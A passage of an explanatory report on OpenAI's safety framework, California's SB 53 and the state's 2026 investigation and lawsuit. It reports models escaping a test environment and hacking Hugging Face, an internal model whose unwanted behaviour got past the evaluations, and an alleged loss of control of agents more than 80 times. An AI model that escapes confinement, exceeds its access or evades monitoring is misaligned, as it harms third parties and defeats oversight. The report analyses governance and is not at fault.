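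That was poor practice, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke the law. A court would have to decide what the framework required, and OpenAI has a reasonable argument based on the framework's purpose. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, but the same reasoning would apply to GPT-5.4 Thinking if OpenAI used it internally on a large scale.

### What happened after the launch

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke out of an internal test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) reported that the models had apparently worked on their own for days. Johnston argued that OpenAI could no longer cite a lack of autonomy in its defence. OpenAI did not say whether the models had reached the Critical level, but promised to publish a technical report after a review with outside advisers.

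The breach shows how quickly the condition in OpenAI's reading could be met. A requirement that starts only after OpenAI has recognised long-range autonomy may start too late. The models involved were newer and stronger than GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the breach is not evidence that GPT-5.4 Thinking had this ability in March.

In July OpenAI described another incident, in which its existing evaluations had missed unwanted behaviour in an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Monitoring caught the behaviour while only a limited group was using the model, so the company could pause access, write new tests and strengthen the safeguards before restoring access. This is a good argument for requiring monitoring before a model is widely used.

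On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out plans to secure the company's research environments and expand its monitoring of the chain of thought. OpenAI had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it rewrote the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring.

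The July breach reportedly fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, and in August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that OpenAI had opposed an earlier version of the bill and supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it. Calvin welcomed the request, saying it helped to have OpenAI acknowledge that a model can be dangerous before its release.

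The actions California has publicly announced against OpenAI concern later events. In February the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into the Midas Project's claim. In August it announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach, and at the end of September it served a subpoena, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

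California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. The office also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI is also accused of obstructing the state's investigations.

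The title page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. One claim, that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, closely resembles the Midas Project's allegation. But the suit centres on how OpenAI tested its models in the summer of 2026, so a ruling might not settle what the framework required when OpenAI released GPT-5.4.
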